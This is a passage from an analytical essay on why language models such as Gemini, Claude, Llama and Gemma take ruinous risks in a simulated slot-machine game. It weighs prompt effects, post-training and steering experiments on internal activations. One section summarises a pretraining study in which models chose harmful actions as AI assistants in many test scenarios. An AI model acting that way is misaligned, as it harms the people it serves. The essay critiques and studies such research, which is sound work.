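| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.4% | 67.6% | 88.1% | 93.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.4% | 42.4% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
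| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 10.8% | 20.5% | 28.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.6% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

Gemini again looks risk-seeking. It took the riskiest gamble in most of its decisions even without a goal prompt, and it had the odds it needed to judge the risk. But it may instead have picked the largest payout without weighing the 10% chance of getting it, which would have led to the same choices.

Claude and Gemma almost never took the riskiest gamble, which is hard to reconcile with a liking for risk. With the goal prompt, Claude's bankruptcy rate doubled, but its share of riskiest gambles rose by only about three percentage points. The prompt seems to have kept Claude playing longer without making it much bolder. In one game with a $10 limit, Claude had $66 left and wrote that it wanted "to reach at least $100 by the end of the game". A player who refuses to leave below $100 and keeps making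 small losing investments will often lose everything.

The shares for the two GPT models are unreliable. Many of their replies hit the length limit before stating a decision, and the researchers' program then recorded the last option mentioned. In the GPT replies that did contain a final decision, the riskiest gamble made up only 5.5% of choices under the base prompt and 19.6% under the goal prompt. The goal prompt still made the models take more risk, but the high shares in the table are probably due largely to how the program recorded the cut-off replies.

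Across all six models, the goal prompt raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to about 36%, while the reward prompt alone made no difference. The cut-off replies may affect this result too, because the two GPT models had the largest increases. The results for Claude and Gemini are more reliable because their replies were complete. Their combined bankruptcy rate was 34% with the base prompt, 39% with the reward prompt, 53% with the goal prompt and 57% with both.

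This is what one would expect of models that play for targets. Stopping at once is the correct way to maximise money in this game, so the reward prompt gives a competent player no reason to bet, while a self-chosen target above $100 does. But the models didn't stop more often when given the reward prompt, which a model that understood the game and tried to follow the prompt would have done.

The evidence is weaker for the two downloadable models. The goal prompt raised Llama's bankruptcy rate by only 3.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 6.6), and Gemma's by 0.3, which could easily be chance. In the slot machine, the reward prompt also had more effect on these two models, raising their bet ratio by about 5.6 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the goal prompt. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that instructions to maximise reward are harmless in general.

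The two GPT models' slot-machine results depend strongly on the prompt. In an experiment with stake limits between $10 and $70, neither model went bankrupt under the base prompt. With all five additions to the prompt, GPT-4.1-mini went bankrupt in 56% of games when it could choose stakes of up to $50 or $70. A habit that prompts can trigger fits these results better than a constant appetite for risk does, though the experiment doesn't show which of the additions was responsible.

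### Unknown odds, stated odds and an instruction to stop

Many slot-machine prompts left out the odds, so betting isn't necessarily foolish. The smallest bet is $5 and loses 50 cents on average. A player who thinks the machine might have favorable odds could reasonably accept that average loss to try it.

A few trial bets can't reveal much about the odds, however. The first win shows that the machine pays three times the stake, so a player would break even by winning one round in three. The true win rate is 30%. It would take about 750 rounds to tell these two rates apart with reasonable confidence (a difference of two standard errors), and the models' games under variable betting lasted between 4 and 28 rounds on average. A model that started by assuming the machine was fair would therefore have seen little evidence against that assumption, though general knowledge about casinos should have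 cast doubt on it. Trying to learn the odds also can't explain staking the whole balance at once.

Raw bankruptcy rates were higher when the prompt gave both the payout and the win rate, although stating the odds should have helped if ignorance were the main problem. The rates were 25% with both and 20% otherwise for GPT-4o-mini, 32% and 17% for Claude, 7.5% and 4.8% for Gemma, and 79% and 70% for Llama. But those prompts also contained more additions on average, and bankruptcy rose from 11.5% with no additions to 59% with all five.

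Among prompts with equal numbers of additions, the order reverses:

| Number of additions | Bankrupt with both odds stated | Bankrupt with one or neither stated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.0% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 27.7% | 35.9% |
| 4 | 42.0% | 46.8% |

The modest apparent benefit of knowing the odds might arise only because prompts that state both odds include the goal and reward prompts less often. Lee and colleagues found that these two prompts raise bankruptcy more than the hints about hidden patterns or the win rate do. With only two additions, a prompt that states both odds has no room for the goal or reward prompt, while seven of the nine other possible pairs contain at least one of them. With four additions, every prompt that leaves out one of the odds contains both the goal and reward prompts, but only one in three of the prompts that state both odds does.

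Telling the models that stopping at once would maximise expected value worked much better. It reduced the average gap in bankruptcy rates between variable and fixed betting from 22.0 to 8.2 percentage points across five models. Neither GPT model went bankrupt even without the instruction, so the whole change came from the other three. Llama's gap fell from 76 to 40 points, Gemini's from 20 to 2, and Gemma's from 14 to about zero.

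The instruction tests for a taste for risk, because someone who likes risk already accepts that gambling loses money and shouldn't be put off by learning the expected value. Yet Gemini almost stopped going bankrupt when given the instruction. Its large bets are therefore weaker evidence of a firm preference for risk than they first appeared, whether it had misjudged the odds or was just following the hint.

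Llama often kept playing even when the correct conclusion was available to it, and it went bankrupt in 47 of its 100 games under variable betting.

### Knowing without doing

Other researchers have measured a similar gap between what a model works out and what it does. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on bandit problems, which resemble a row of slot machines with different average payouts. The player must divide 50 turns between trying new machines and returning to the best one so far.

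In one experiment, the researchers asked the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out a standard algorithm for such problems, calculate the scores it needed and then choose. The algorithm gives extra credit to options that the player has rarely tried. The model's calculation picked out the right option 87% of the time. Even in those cases, the model chose the best of the options it had already tried 58% of the time and the best option overall only 21% of the time. The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%.

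Llama's 47 bankruptcies could be a failure of this kind, although the two tasks are quite different. By "greedy", Schmied and colleagues mean that a model settles too early on something that has worked, not that it takes large risks. Their models explored too little, and the 27-billion-parameter version tried only about 45% of the options when there were 20. This makes it less likely that language models keep betting on a slot machine out of curiosity.

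The same experiments suggest another reason why a model might keep betting. The smallest Gemma 2 model, with 2 billion parameters, tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its history, even if that action earned poor rewards. With long runs of repetition it did so 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest model. In the slot-machine game the history consists entirely of bets, because stopping ends the game. A model with this habit would keep betting even if it had no liking for risk, no target and no belief about luck. The Gemma model that Lee and colleagues tested is between these two in size, and nobody has checked whether the habit affects its play.

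### What post-training does

The version of the reward-seeking explanation that blames rewards in post-training has a problem. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, normally aims to raise the average reward. That goal is risk-neutral, so a 30% chance of 300 points counts the same as 90 certain points. A model that applied it perfectly to the slot machine would stop before the first round, because the bets lose money on average.

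Schmied and colleagues provide some evidence about the effects of such training. They used reinforcement learning to train the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models on bandit problems, rewarding the reasoning and choices that led to higher payouts. Both models came closer to the best possible play. The smaller one also tried about 12% more of the options, and when its history contained few repetitions, it repeated its most frequent action 35% of the time instead of 70%. The training produced no sign of compulsive play, but a bandit problem has no balance to lose and no stakes to set, so a model could have become careless about ruin without the researchers noticing.

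*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) more directly compares risky choices by versions of the Qwen and Olmo models from before and after training in mathematical reasoning. The training generally made the choices more rational when the prompt set out the gambles explicitly, but the effect was less consistent when the gambles were implicit. In the open models with public checkpoints from each stage of post-training, neither preference tuning nor reinforcement learning had a systematic effect. The paper suggests that the difference between reasoning and conversational models may instead come from supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which a model imitates example answers.

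If that is right, rewards are unlikely to be the source of risky choices, at least in these models. But a null result in a few small models can't rule out an effect elsewhere, and a single choice between gambles doesn't test how a model behaves after a run of losses.

Some kinds of post-training seem to make models more cautious. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) took a version of Mistral 7B with little prior training in ethical behaviour and fine-tuned it on about 180 question-and-answer items that favoured harmless, helpful and honest replies. When asked what kind of investor it was, the original model mostly called itself risk-neutral, while the fine-tuned model called itself risk-averse 98% of the time. The fine-tuned model also put less money into a gamble with equal chances of doubling the investment or losing it. Telling it to be risk-loving didn't easily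 reverse the change.

The expanded version of the study, *AI as Decision-Maker* (2025), covers 50 models and five measures of risk attitude. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Qwen, and estimated that a 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. If post-training in general made models take risks in pursuit of reward, we would expect nearly the opposite.

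These tests differ from the slot machine in an important way. In one of them, the model can invest part of $10 with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake. If the winnings come on top of the returned stake, as in the original experiment with people, the average result per dollar is

0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67 = +0.155

which is a gain of about 15 cents. Investing less then really does show caution, because it means giving up money. In the slot machine, betting less is also the way to earn more, so a low stake could come from caution or from good arithmetic. (A model that took "two and a half times" to include the stake would calculate a loss of 17.5 cents, so even this test may partly measure how the model reads the question.)

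The result also shouldn't be applied directly because a model that has learned to decline dangerous requests might describe itself as cautious and turn down a one-off investment, yet still chase a target over twenty rounds. Post-training didn't stop the six models in the slot-machine study from going bankrupt. A fair comparison would need the same model's bets before and after each stage of training, but Lee and colleagues tested only the finished versions.

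*Mitigating Gambling-Like Risk-Taking Behaviors in Large Language Models* makes the strongest claim that reward training causes gambling-like behaviour and that different training can fix it. Its method penalises errors more than it rewards correct answers, typically by a factor of 2.25, and lowers the model's tolerance for risk after recent mistakes. It reports that a version of Llama 2 trained this way had a loss-chasing rate of 0.089, compared with 0.187 for GPT-4.

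There are good reasons to set these results aside. The paper gives tables of scores but no sample sizes, data or code. Its abstract reports a 24.3% reduction in loss chasing, but its results section reports 52.4%. The values for overconfidence, one of its main measures, also appear impossible under the paper's own definition, which is the amount by which a model's confidence exceeds one divided by the true uncertainty. If confidence and uncertainty both run from 0 to 1, as such scores normally do, one divided by the uncertainty is never below 1, so overconfidence is always zero. But the paper reports values between 0.156 and 0.298.

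Even if the numbers were sound, they would be weak evidence about how models play slot machines. The paper uses "loss chasing" to mean giving riskier answers after negative feedback, such as offering a doubtful historical fact after getting an earlier one wrong. It links this behavior to rewards in training by analogy with gamblers, and doesn't test the link by comparing models trained with different rewards.

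Developers can deliberately change a model's attitude to risk, as *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) attempt to do. The effect of ordinary post-training is less clear and may be changing as models improve. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that newer models are more risk-neutral than older ones when they choose between a gamble and a sure option in realistic scenarios. It suggests that newer models have become better at calculating both expected values and taking the higher one. Models that chose cautiously tended to discuss other considerations in their written reasoning, while risk-neutral models either left these out or concluded that the higher expected value outweighed them. This interpretation assumes that the written reasoning reflects how the models decide.

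A model that applied this rule consistently would leave the slot machine immediately if it knew the odds and had no target to reach. It would be much more likely to go broke on a machine with favorable odds. If a win paid four times the stake instead of three, each dollar staked would gain 20 cents on average, and a player who cared only about expected money would stake the whole balance in every round. The chance of having any money left after five rounds would be about one in 400.

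## What do the models' internal states show?

Anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, so researchers can observe and alter the calculations behind their bets. In 2025, Lee and colleagues did this with Llama and took the results as evidence that language models internalise human biases. In 2026, they ran new experiments on both models and found that a combination of internal features could predict bets but had no causal effect on them.

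### Inside one betting decision

In the example prompt, the player has lost four bets in a row and has $55 left. The model receives this prompt as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama holds a list of 4,096 numbers for each token, and its 32 layers of calculation revise these lists in sequence. The final token's list then determines the probability of each possible next token, such as the first piece of "Bet" or "Quit". Researchers call the list at a given layer the model's activations or hidden state, written here as h.

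A *readout* predicts behaviour from h. Researchers record h at thousands of decisions, together with the bets that followed, and find the weights w that make this prediction as accurate as possible:

predicted bet ratio = w · h + constant

The dot means multiplying each number in h by its own weight and adding up the results. If the prediction also works in new games, h contains information about the coming bet, but the model may not use it. Suppose one number in h tracks recent losses, another sets the stake, and the two usually rise together. A readout could predict the stake from the first number alone, but changing that number wouldn't change the stake.

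*Steering* tests for such an effect. While the model is working on its answer, researchers add a direction v, which is another list of numbers of the same length:

h → h + d × v

The dose d sets the strength of the push, and a negative dose pushes the opposite way. Researchers can also remove a direction by subtracting the part of h that lies along it. If the player would have staked $25 without the change but stakes $10 with it, the direction affects the bet. But almost any large enough disturbance will change what a model writes, so researchers have to compare the effect with that of random directions of the same size.

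A *sparse autoencoder* makes h easier to interpret. Single numbers in h rarely have a clear meaning, so this second, smaller network rewrites h as a sum of features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Each v is a feature's fixed direction, and each f measures how active that feature is. Most f values are zero at any one time. The dictionary for Llama has 32,768 features per layer, and only a few might be active when the player has $55. One might respond to runs of losses and another to dollar amounts.

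*Activation patching* replaces part of the hidden state with values from a different situation. Researchers could replace one feature's value at the $55 decision with its average from games in which Llama quit, convert the features back into h and let the model continue. If Llama then quits more often, the feature affects quitting.

### Safe and risky features in Llama

In the 2025 experiment, Lee and colleagues recorded Llama's features at the last decision of each slot-machine game. Llama stopped in 6,189 games and went bankrupt in 211. Of 7,594 active features in layers 25 to 31, 3,365 differed between the two groups, meaning they passed a strict significance test and had a Cohen's d (the difference between the group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation) above 0.3 in either direction. The largest value was 1.67. If that feature's activity followed a bell curve in both groups,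 it would be higher in a random bankrupt game than in a random stopped game about 88% of the time.

The researchers then replaced features' values with their averages from the bankrupt or stopped games, running 30 trials per condition. They classified 441 features as causal, 361 of them "safe" and 80 "risky".

| Features patched | Original situation | Change in stopping (percentage points) | Change in bankruptcy (percentage points) |
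|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | +29.6 | not given |
| Safe | Risky | +28.4 | −14.2 |
| Risky | Safe | −6.4 | not given |
| Risky | Risky | −7.8 | +11.7 |

The paper's summary says that safe features reduce bankruptcy by 29.6%, but that figure is the increase in stopping. The paper is also unclear about how many features the researchers tested. The text describes the 441 features as a selection from the 3,365, while a figure caption gives the number analysed as 1,366.

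The bigger problem is the choice of groups. Bankrupt games always end with a bet, and stopped games with a decision to quit. Layers 25 to 31 are the model's last seven, close to where it produces its output. A feature there could therefore separate the groups just because it makes the word "Quit" more likely. Patching it in would make Llama stop more often, but would reveal little about why Llama bet.

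Thirty trials are also very few for testing single features. If Llama stops half the time, the difference between two sets of 30 trials has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so an effect needs to be about 25 points to be distinguishable from chance. Features that pass such a test will tend to have large measured effects partly by luck. The average effects of the risky features are too small for 30 trials to detect reliably in any one feature. The researchers compared safe features with risky ones, but a comparison with randomly chosen features would have shown how much patching disturbs Llama in general.

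Despite these problems, it is plausible that some of the safe features help Llama stop, because patching produced a large increase of nearly 30 points in both kinds of situation. But the stronger conclusion in the paper's abstract is that abstract decision-making features control the behaviour, "not merely" prompts. This is a false choice, because a prompt can only affect a bet by changing the model's activations.

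### How well activations predict a bet

For the 2026 experiments, Lee and colleagues measured risky play round by round instead of comparing only how games ended. Because the balance and the round number already predict a good deal about the next bet, the researchers first removed the part of each measure that these two could predict, then tested whether the 200 most relevant sparse features could predict the rest.

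They report R², the share of the remaining variation that the readout explains. A value of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean no improvement on always guessing the average. In the slot machine, the results at layer 22 were:

| Measure | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Bet ratio | 0.167 | 0.109 |
| Loss chasing | 0.059 | 0.106 |
| Staking at least half the balance | 0.051 | 0.036 |

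Even the best of these readouts, with an R² of 0.167, has a typical error only about 9% smaller than guessing the average every time would give. Readouts predicted a yes-or-no version of loss chasing better, with an R² of 0.24 for Gemma and 0.32 for Llama. They also did better in the investment game, where R² for the bet ratio was 0.20 for Gemma and 0.27 for Llama.

The weak predictions are probably real. The readouts stopped working when the researchers shuffled the labels, and the yes-or-no readout also worked on prompt combinations it had not seen in training. The researchers also kept the test games out of the adjustment for balance and round number. Including them leaks information about the answers into the test, which in one case raised Llama's R² from 0.29 to 0.78.

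It's less clear how much the sparse features add to an ordinary record of the game. Predicting Gemma's slot-machine bets from a simple game log gave an R² of 0.140, compared with 0.167 from the sparse features and 0.205 from both together. Adding the sparse features to a more detailed log, with 65 variables, improved R² by 0.044 when the readout was tested on new games, but by only 0.002 on new game states. Adding raw activations instead improved it by 0.059 in both tests. Gemma's activations therefore contain information about the coming bet that even the detailed log lacks, but the sparse features may capture little of it.

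### Changing the bet

For the main steering experiment, the researchers built a direction from the models' own bets. They adjusted the bet ratios for balance and round number, then subtracted the average hidden state in the quarter of rounds with the lowest adjusted ratios from the average in the quarter with the highest. They used only rounds without the goal prompt and excluded the games reserved for testing.

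The researchers added this direction to six consecutive layers, 16 to 21 in Gemma and 14 to 19 in Llama. One unit of dose was 3% of the typical size of the hidden state, and the doses ran from −3 to +3, with 200 trials at each. The trials started from the same game situations at every dose so that matching decisions could be compared.

They also tested two other directions. One was the sparse-feature readout converted back into a direction in h. The other tracked the player's balance, to check whether the high-bet direction was only changing the model's representation of how much money was left.

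| Direction | Gemma: change in bet ratio per unit added | Gemma: change when removed | Llama: change when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High bets minus low bets | +0.046 | −0.037 | −0.052 |
| Sparse-feature readout | +0.008 | −0.003 | −0.019 |
| Balance | +0.007 | +0.046 | −0.006 |

Adding the high-bet direction to Gemma raised its bets much more than adding a typical random direction did. Adding either of the other two directions had no more effect than adding a random one. In Llama, the high-bet direction also had a larger effect than random directions at the strongest dose. Removing either of the other two directions from Llama made no reliable difference.

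Removing the direction lowered Gemma's average bet ratio from 0.066 to 0.028. Among the matching decisions that changed, the ratio fell in 62 and rose in 17. An average of 2.8% on a balance near $100 is less than the $5 minimum bet, so many of these decisions must have been to stop. The direction may therefore affect whether Gemma continues as well as how much it bets. Llama's average fell from 0.211 to 0.159, with the ratio falling in 46 decisions and rising in 24. Its average was still about three quarters of the original value, so the direction explains at most part of Llama's play.

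Removing the balance direction from Gemma unexpectedly raised its bet ratio by 0.046, a larger change than the decrease from removing the high-bet direction. Adding the balance direction had no unusual effect. Lee and colleagues conclude that the part of the hidden state that tracks the balance limits how much Gemma bets. If so, Gemma takes account of how much money it has left, and its losses are less likely to come from not knowing its balance.

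The evidence from adding directions is stronger for Gemma than for Llama because the researchers tested 20 random directions on Gemma but only five on Llama. They report z scores, the number of standard deviations between the tested direction's effect and the average effect of the random directions. Llama's z score of 3.97 would normally mean that the probability of a result this far from the average by chance is below 1 in 10,000, but five random directions give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. After accounting for this, the probability is about 2% if the effects of random directions follow a bell curve. Without that assumption, a direction with no special effect would rank first among the six about one time in six.

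Strong doses also produced replies that the researchers couldn't read as bets. They accepted a dose if at least 80% of Gemma's replies were readable, but required only 50% for Llama. A dose that leaves up to half of the replies unreadable may change more than the model's attitude to risk.

### Why the sparse-feature readout failed

The researchers also fitted a readout for the same target directly on raw activations, and this one, unlike the readout built on sparse features, did move bets. The bet ratio rose from 0.034 at a dose of −2 to 0.206 at +3. The evidence is weaker than for the high-bet direction because they didn't compare the readout with random directions and had to drop the −3 dose, where too many replies were unreadable. Still, the size of the change suggests that the earlier readout failed to move bets because of the sparse features, rather than because the activations that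 predict a bet are different from those that cause it.

A sparse autoencoder reproduces the hidden state only approximately, so it could lose the part that matters for the bet. Choosing 200 features because they predict bets could also favour features that react to the game without influencing the decision. In Gemma, the researchers copied the layer-22 readout to earlier layers, where it might not fit. A poor fit can't be the whole explanation, because removing the readout also had no clear effect in Llama, where they fitted it separately at each layer.

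*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes the general problem in its subtitle, which is that a feature's label may name "an activation regime rather than a causal axis". For example, a feature might be labelled "risky" because it is most active during reckless bets. That label only describes when the feature is active, and turning the feature up may not change the next bet.

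The 2026 failure means that a feature's association with risky play is poor grounds for calling it a cause. It doesn't directly refute the 2025 patching result, because the 2025 experiment changed features in later layers of Llama, while the 2026 experiment combined many features into a single direction.

### Steering risk in other experiments

Independent work supports the finding that raw activations contain directions that affect risky choices. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) studied the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B by repeatedly offering it two gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100 and random probabilities. The gamble it chose stayed for the next round, and a new one replaced the other.

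After 3,000 choices, the gambles that Gemma had kept gave a picture of its preferences. The method assumes that Gemma chooses a new gamble z′ over the current gamble z with probability

π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

where π measures how much it favours each gamble. If it favours one gamble twice as much as another, it chooses that gamble two thirds of the time when the two meet. In the long run, it also holds that gamble twice as often.

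The researchers then fitted a regression to predict these preferences from Gemma's raw activations, and used the regression's weights as a steering direction. Adding this direction to the activations made Gemma more likely to choose gambles such as an 80% chance of $4,000 over a certain $3,000, and subtracting it made Gemma less likely to. Steering also changed Gemma's ratings of how risky 150 real activities were. When steered towards risk, Gemma described stealing an extra cable connection as "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts.

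Another direction was the difference between Gemma's activations for words such as "danger" and "gamble" and its activations for words such as "safety" and "caution". This direction had little effect on Gemma's choices, so Gemma seems to represent the topic of risk differently from the willingness to take it. This matters for the story version of the human-text explanation, because finding that gambling words activate a feature wouldn't show that the feature makes the model gamble.

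Zhu and colleagues also found that neither expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of rational choice under risk, nor prospect theory captured Gemma's overall pattern of preferences. This is some evidence that Gemma didn't simply copy people's usual attitude to risk. But they tested single choices with stated odds, and they compared their direction with two other constructed directions instead of random ones. The results show that researchers can steer Gemma's choices about risk, but not that the same direction would make it chase losses.

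In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied losses using Imas's distinction between paper losses and realised losses, where money has changed hands. Across 25 models, larger realised losses led to higher bets, whereas people tend to bet less after such losses. Walsh and Barkett then looked inside Gemma 3 4B, a newer and smaller model than the Gemma in the slot-machine study. They found a direction in the model's layer 18 activations that distinguished realised from paper outcomes in 91% of the pairs they hadn't used to build it.

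Steering along this direction barely affected Gemma's bets. The average bet rose by about 7 Swiss francs when the researchers steered towards "realised" at a strength of 50, and by about 12 when they steered towards "paper" at the same strength. The median change was zero in both cases. If this direction controlled betting, steering one way should have raised bets and steering the other way should have lowered them.

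This failure may be due more to the steering method than to Gemma. Walsh and Barkett changed one layer at the final token, while Lee and colleagues changed six layers at every token. Walsh and Barkett also steered Gemma with a slightly different version of the direction while asking it directly whether each outcome was realised or on paper. Even the strongest intervention raised the share of "realised" answers only from 14% to 20%. Steering that barely changes Gemma's answer to this question isn't a good test of whether the distinction affects its bets.

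### From one game to another

If Gemma has a general tendency to take risks, the same direction should make it take more risks in different games. Lee and colleagues tested this with directions from three games. The slot-machine direction came from the size of Gemma's bets, the investment direction from its choice of risky options, and the third from the mystery wheel, a game in which the model decides whether to spin. They also combined the three directions into a shared one.

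For each of twelve pairings of a direction with a game, the researchers predicted whether adding the direction would increase or decrease risky play, based on its angle to the game's own direction. They excluded two pairings because the directions were nearly at right angles. Seven of the other ten predictions held, one fewer than the minimum the researchers had set beforehand for the test to succeed.

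| Direction added to Gemma | Slot machine: bet ratio | Investment game: risky choices | Mystery wheel: spins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine | Up, as predicted | Down, as predicted | Up (not counted) |
| Investment game | Down, as predicted | Up, as predicted | No clear change |
| Mystery wheel | Up (not counted) | Up, as predicted | No clear change |
| Shared | Down, as predicted | Up, as predicted | No clear change |

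All three misses were in the mystery wheel, where Gemma already chose to spin 82% of the time, so the rate had little room to rise. That may well explain the misses, but the test still failed by the researchers' own standard. The researchers also compared the results with only three random directions for each game.

The seven successes are weaker evidence of a general taste for risk than the total suggests. In two of them, the direction was tested in the game it came from. In three of the other five, the researchers correctly predicted that the direction would *reduce* risky play. The slot-machine direction raised Gemma's bets on the slot machine but led it to choose fewer risky investments. The shared direction lowered its slot-machine bets and led it to choose more risky investments. These results show that researchers can use the geometry of the hidden states to predict the effects of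 steering, but a direction that represented a general taste for risk should change risky play the same way in both games.

The explanation may be that staking a lot is different from choosing a risky option. In the investment game, Gemma's direction for larger investments pointed away from its direction for riskier options, with a cosine of −0.67 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction). But the directions for larger stakes in the three games pointed roughly the same way, with cosines between 0.43 and 0.67. Gemma may therefore have a common tendency to stake more or less across games, without a common preference for riskier options.

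The common tendency might be to write larger numbers rather than to take risks. A larger stake is also a larger number, so a direction that makes Gemma write larger numbers would pass many of the same tests. The increase in wheel spins counts against this explanation, since deciding to spin doesn't involve choosing an amount. A simple check would be to steer Gemma with the same direction while it answers harmless questions about quantities, such as how many chairs a meeting room needs.

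Transfer was weaker on Llama. The slot-machine direction raised bets in the slot machine, but the investment and mystery-wheel directions had the opposite of the intended effect, even in their own games. The sparse features that predicted Llama's bet ratio also varied more by game. Any two games shared between 5.5% and 14% of the 200 selected features, compared with 56% to 67.5% for Gemma.

Gemma's advantage disappeared in another test, for a shared direction that separates games ending in bankruptcy from games the model quit. In all three games, once the researchers removed the influence of the balance, Gemma's shared direction separated the endings worse than random directions did. Llama's still did better than random, though only negligibly in the investment game. The results for the two models therefore conflict, and neither model has a clear internal setting that governs risk in every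 game.

### Why internal causes don't reveal origins

Gambling that a model copies from people is also caused by its internal states. Suppose developers trained one model only on stories about reckless gamblers and another to chase high scores. Both would have hidden states that come before large bets and others that come before small ones. Subtracting the small-bet average from the large-bet average would probably give a direction for each model, and adding that direction to the model's hidden states might raise its bets. The experiment would then have the same result for both models, even though they learned to gamble in different ways.

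Bayes' rule expresses this more exactly. Let E be the finding that a direction changes the size of bets:

odds of copying after E = odds before E × P(E if copied) / P(E if not copied)

If such a direction is about equally likely under both explanations, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. A larger steering effect or tests of more random directions would make E more certain, but wouldn't help show where the behaviour comes from.

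Internal evidence is more useful when the explanations predict different results. To test whether models copy gamblers from human stories, researchers could find a direction in a model's activations that separates stories about reckless gamblers from stories about careful ones, then remove it while the model plays. If bets fell in the casino game but not in a plainly worded version of the same gamble, that would favour the copying explanation. If removing a direction derived from the model's own bets lowered them equally with both wordings, a more general tendency would be more plausible.

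Researchers could test the reward-seeking explanation by checking whether the model's activations track the distance to its target. They could give the model a $100 balance and a $200 target, then patch in activations from a prompt with the same balance but a $120 target. If the stake fell to suit the smaller target, this would suggest that the target drives the bet.

Lee and colleagues found that the high-bet direction in Gemma had a stronger effect with the goal prompt (0.047 per unit of dose) than without it (0.036), and a weaker effect with the reward prompt (0.022). The result for Llama was the opposite but too fragile to interpret. They also copied the output of Gemma's layer 22 from a run with the goal prompt into a run without it. The bet ratio stayed between 0.07 and 0.08, close to the 0.05 without the goal prompt and far below the 0.22 with it. It is therefore still unclear how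 the goal prompt raises Gemma's bets.

To learn where the high-bet direction comes from, researchers could look for it in the same model before and after post-training. If it already affected bets after pretraining, later rewards couldn't have created it, although they might have strengthened it. If it appeared only after a particular stage of post-training, that stage would be the most likely cause. Even a direction from pretraining might come from arithmetic or financial writing rather than gambling stories, and telling these sources apart would require changing the text that the model learns from.

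## Which experiments would tell the explanations apart?

Many existing results, such as higher stakes after a loss, fit more than one explanation. The table compares five experiments that could better distinguish between them, assuming that the prompt always states the odds. An asterisk marks a prediction shared with at least one other explanation in the same row, so that result wouldn't separate them.

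| Experiment | Human text | Reward-seeking | Internal tendency | Plain miscalculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain models with and without gambling text | Less risky betting without it | No difference* | No prediction | No difference* |
| Test the same model at each training stage | Risky betting before post-training | Risky betting appears or grows after training on rewards | No prediction about the stage | Risky betting falls as arithmetic improves |
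| Remove the casino words | Story version: less risky betting. Bias version: no change* | No change* | No change* | No change* |
| Change the objective | Little change* | Bets follow the objective | Little change* | Bets improve once the prompt supplies the best stake |
| Reorder past wins and losses, with the same balance | Bets follow streaks* | No change* | Bets follow streaks in every game*, or no change* | No change* |

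The internal-tendency explanation makes few predictions about these experiments because a stable tendency could have any source. It mainly predicts that a model will take similar risks in different games, so researchers would have to run each experiment on several games to test it.

### Training with and without gambling text

Researchers could test whether gambling text causes the risky betting by pretraining two small models on the same text, but leaving passages about gambling out of one model's training data, and then comparing how the models play.

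Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with text about AI. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, slightly smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents about AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, using a list of blocked terms, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. Each model then chose between an acceptable and a harmful action for an AI assistant in thousands of scenarios. The ordinary model chose the harmful action 45% of the time, and the filtered model 31%. A third model, also trained on synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, chose it 9% of the time.

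Training a model on text about a kind of behaviour can therefore change the model's own choices, which makes the human-text explanation more plausible, but this evidence doesn't show that gambling text has this effect. Researchers would also need to test the gambling models both before and after post-training, because a model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI behaved worse than the ordinary model before post-training but better after it.

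The main confound is that models also learn probability from text about gambling. A model trained without that text might bet differently because it is worse at calculating odds. Zhu and colleagues found that the better their arithmetic models were at calculating expected values, the better the models' internal representations generally predicted human choices, so a loss of skill could also make a model look less human. Researchers could replace the gambling text with probability lessons that don't mention gambling, then check that the resulting model calculates odds as well as one trained on the gambling text.

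If a model trained without gambling text bets as riskily as one trained with it, gambling text probably isn't the source of the risky betting, although both models could have learned a more general bias from writing about other risks. If the model trained without gambling text bets less riskily and the two are equally good at arithmetic, neither miscalculation nor reward-seeking would explain the difference.

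Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Changing only the last tenth of the training text would take much less computing time, and in their experiment this produced most of the benefit of the added documents. But both gambling models would already have been trained on gambling text in the first nine tenths, so the experiment could test whether more of it increases risky betting, but not whether a model needs any gambling text to bet that way.

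### The same game at each stage of training

Researchers could also give the same slot machine to a model's base version (after pretraining only), its instruction-tuned version and its reward-trained version.

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compared models before and after instruction tuning, using lotteries and a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance. On the test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 27.8 before tuning and 25.6 after, and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 26.9 before and 22.7 after. All four scores count as average. The tuned Llama is the same model that went bankrupt in 72% of slot-machine games with variable betting, so an average score on this test does not guarantee moderate play.

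Instruction tuning more clearly changed how the models responded to prompts. The base Llama scored 21.4 when told to be cautious and 31.2 when told to be aggressive, while the tuned version scored 14.7 and 42.2. Tuning could therefore strengthen the effect of a goal prompt without giving the model a preference for risk.

Wang and colleagues also tested a version of Llama trained to reason, but it had learned by imitating answers from a reward-trained model, so its results can't show the effect of the rewards themselves.

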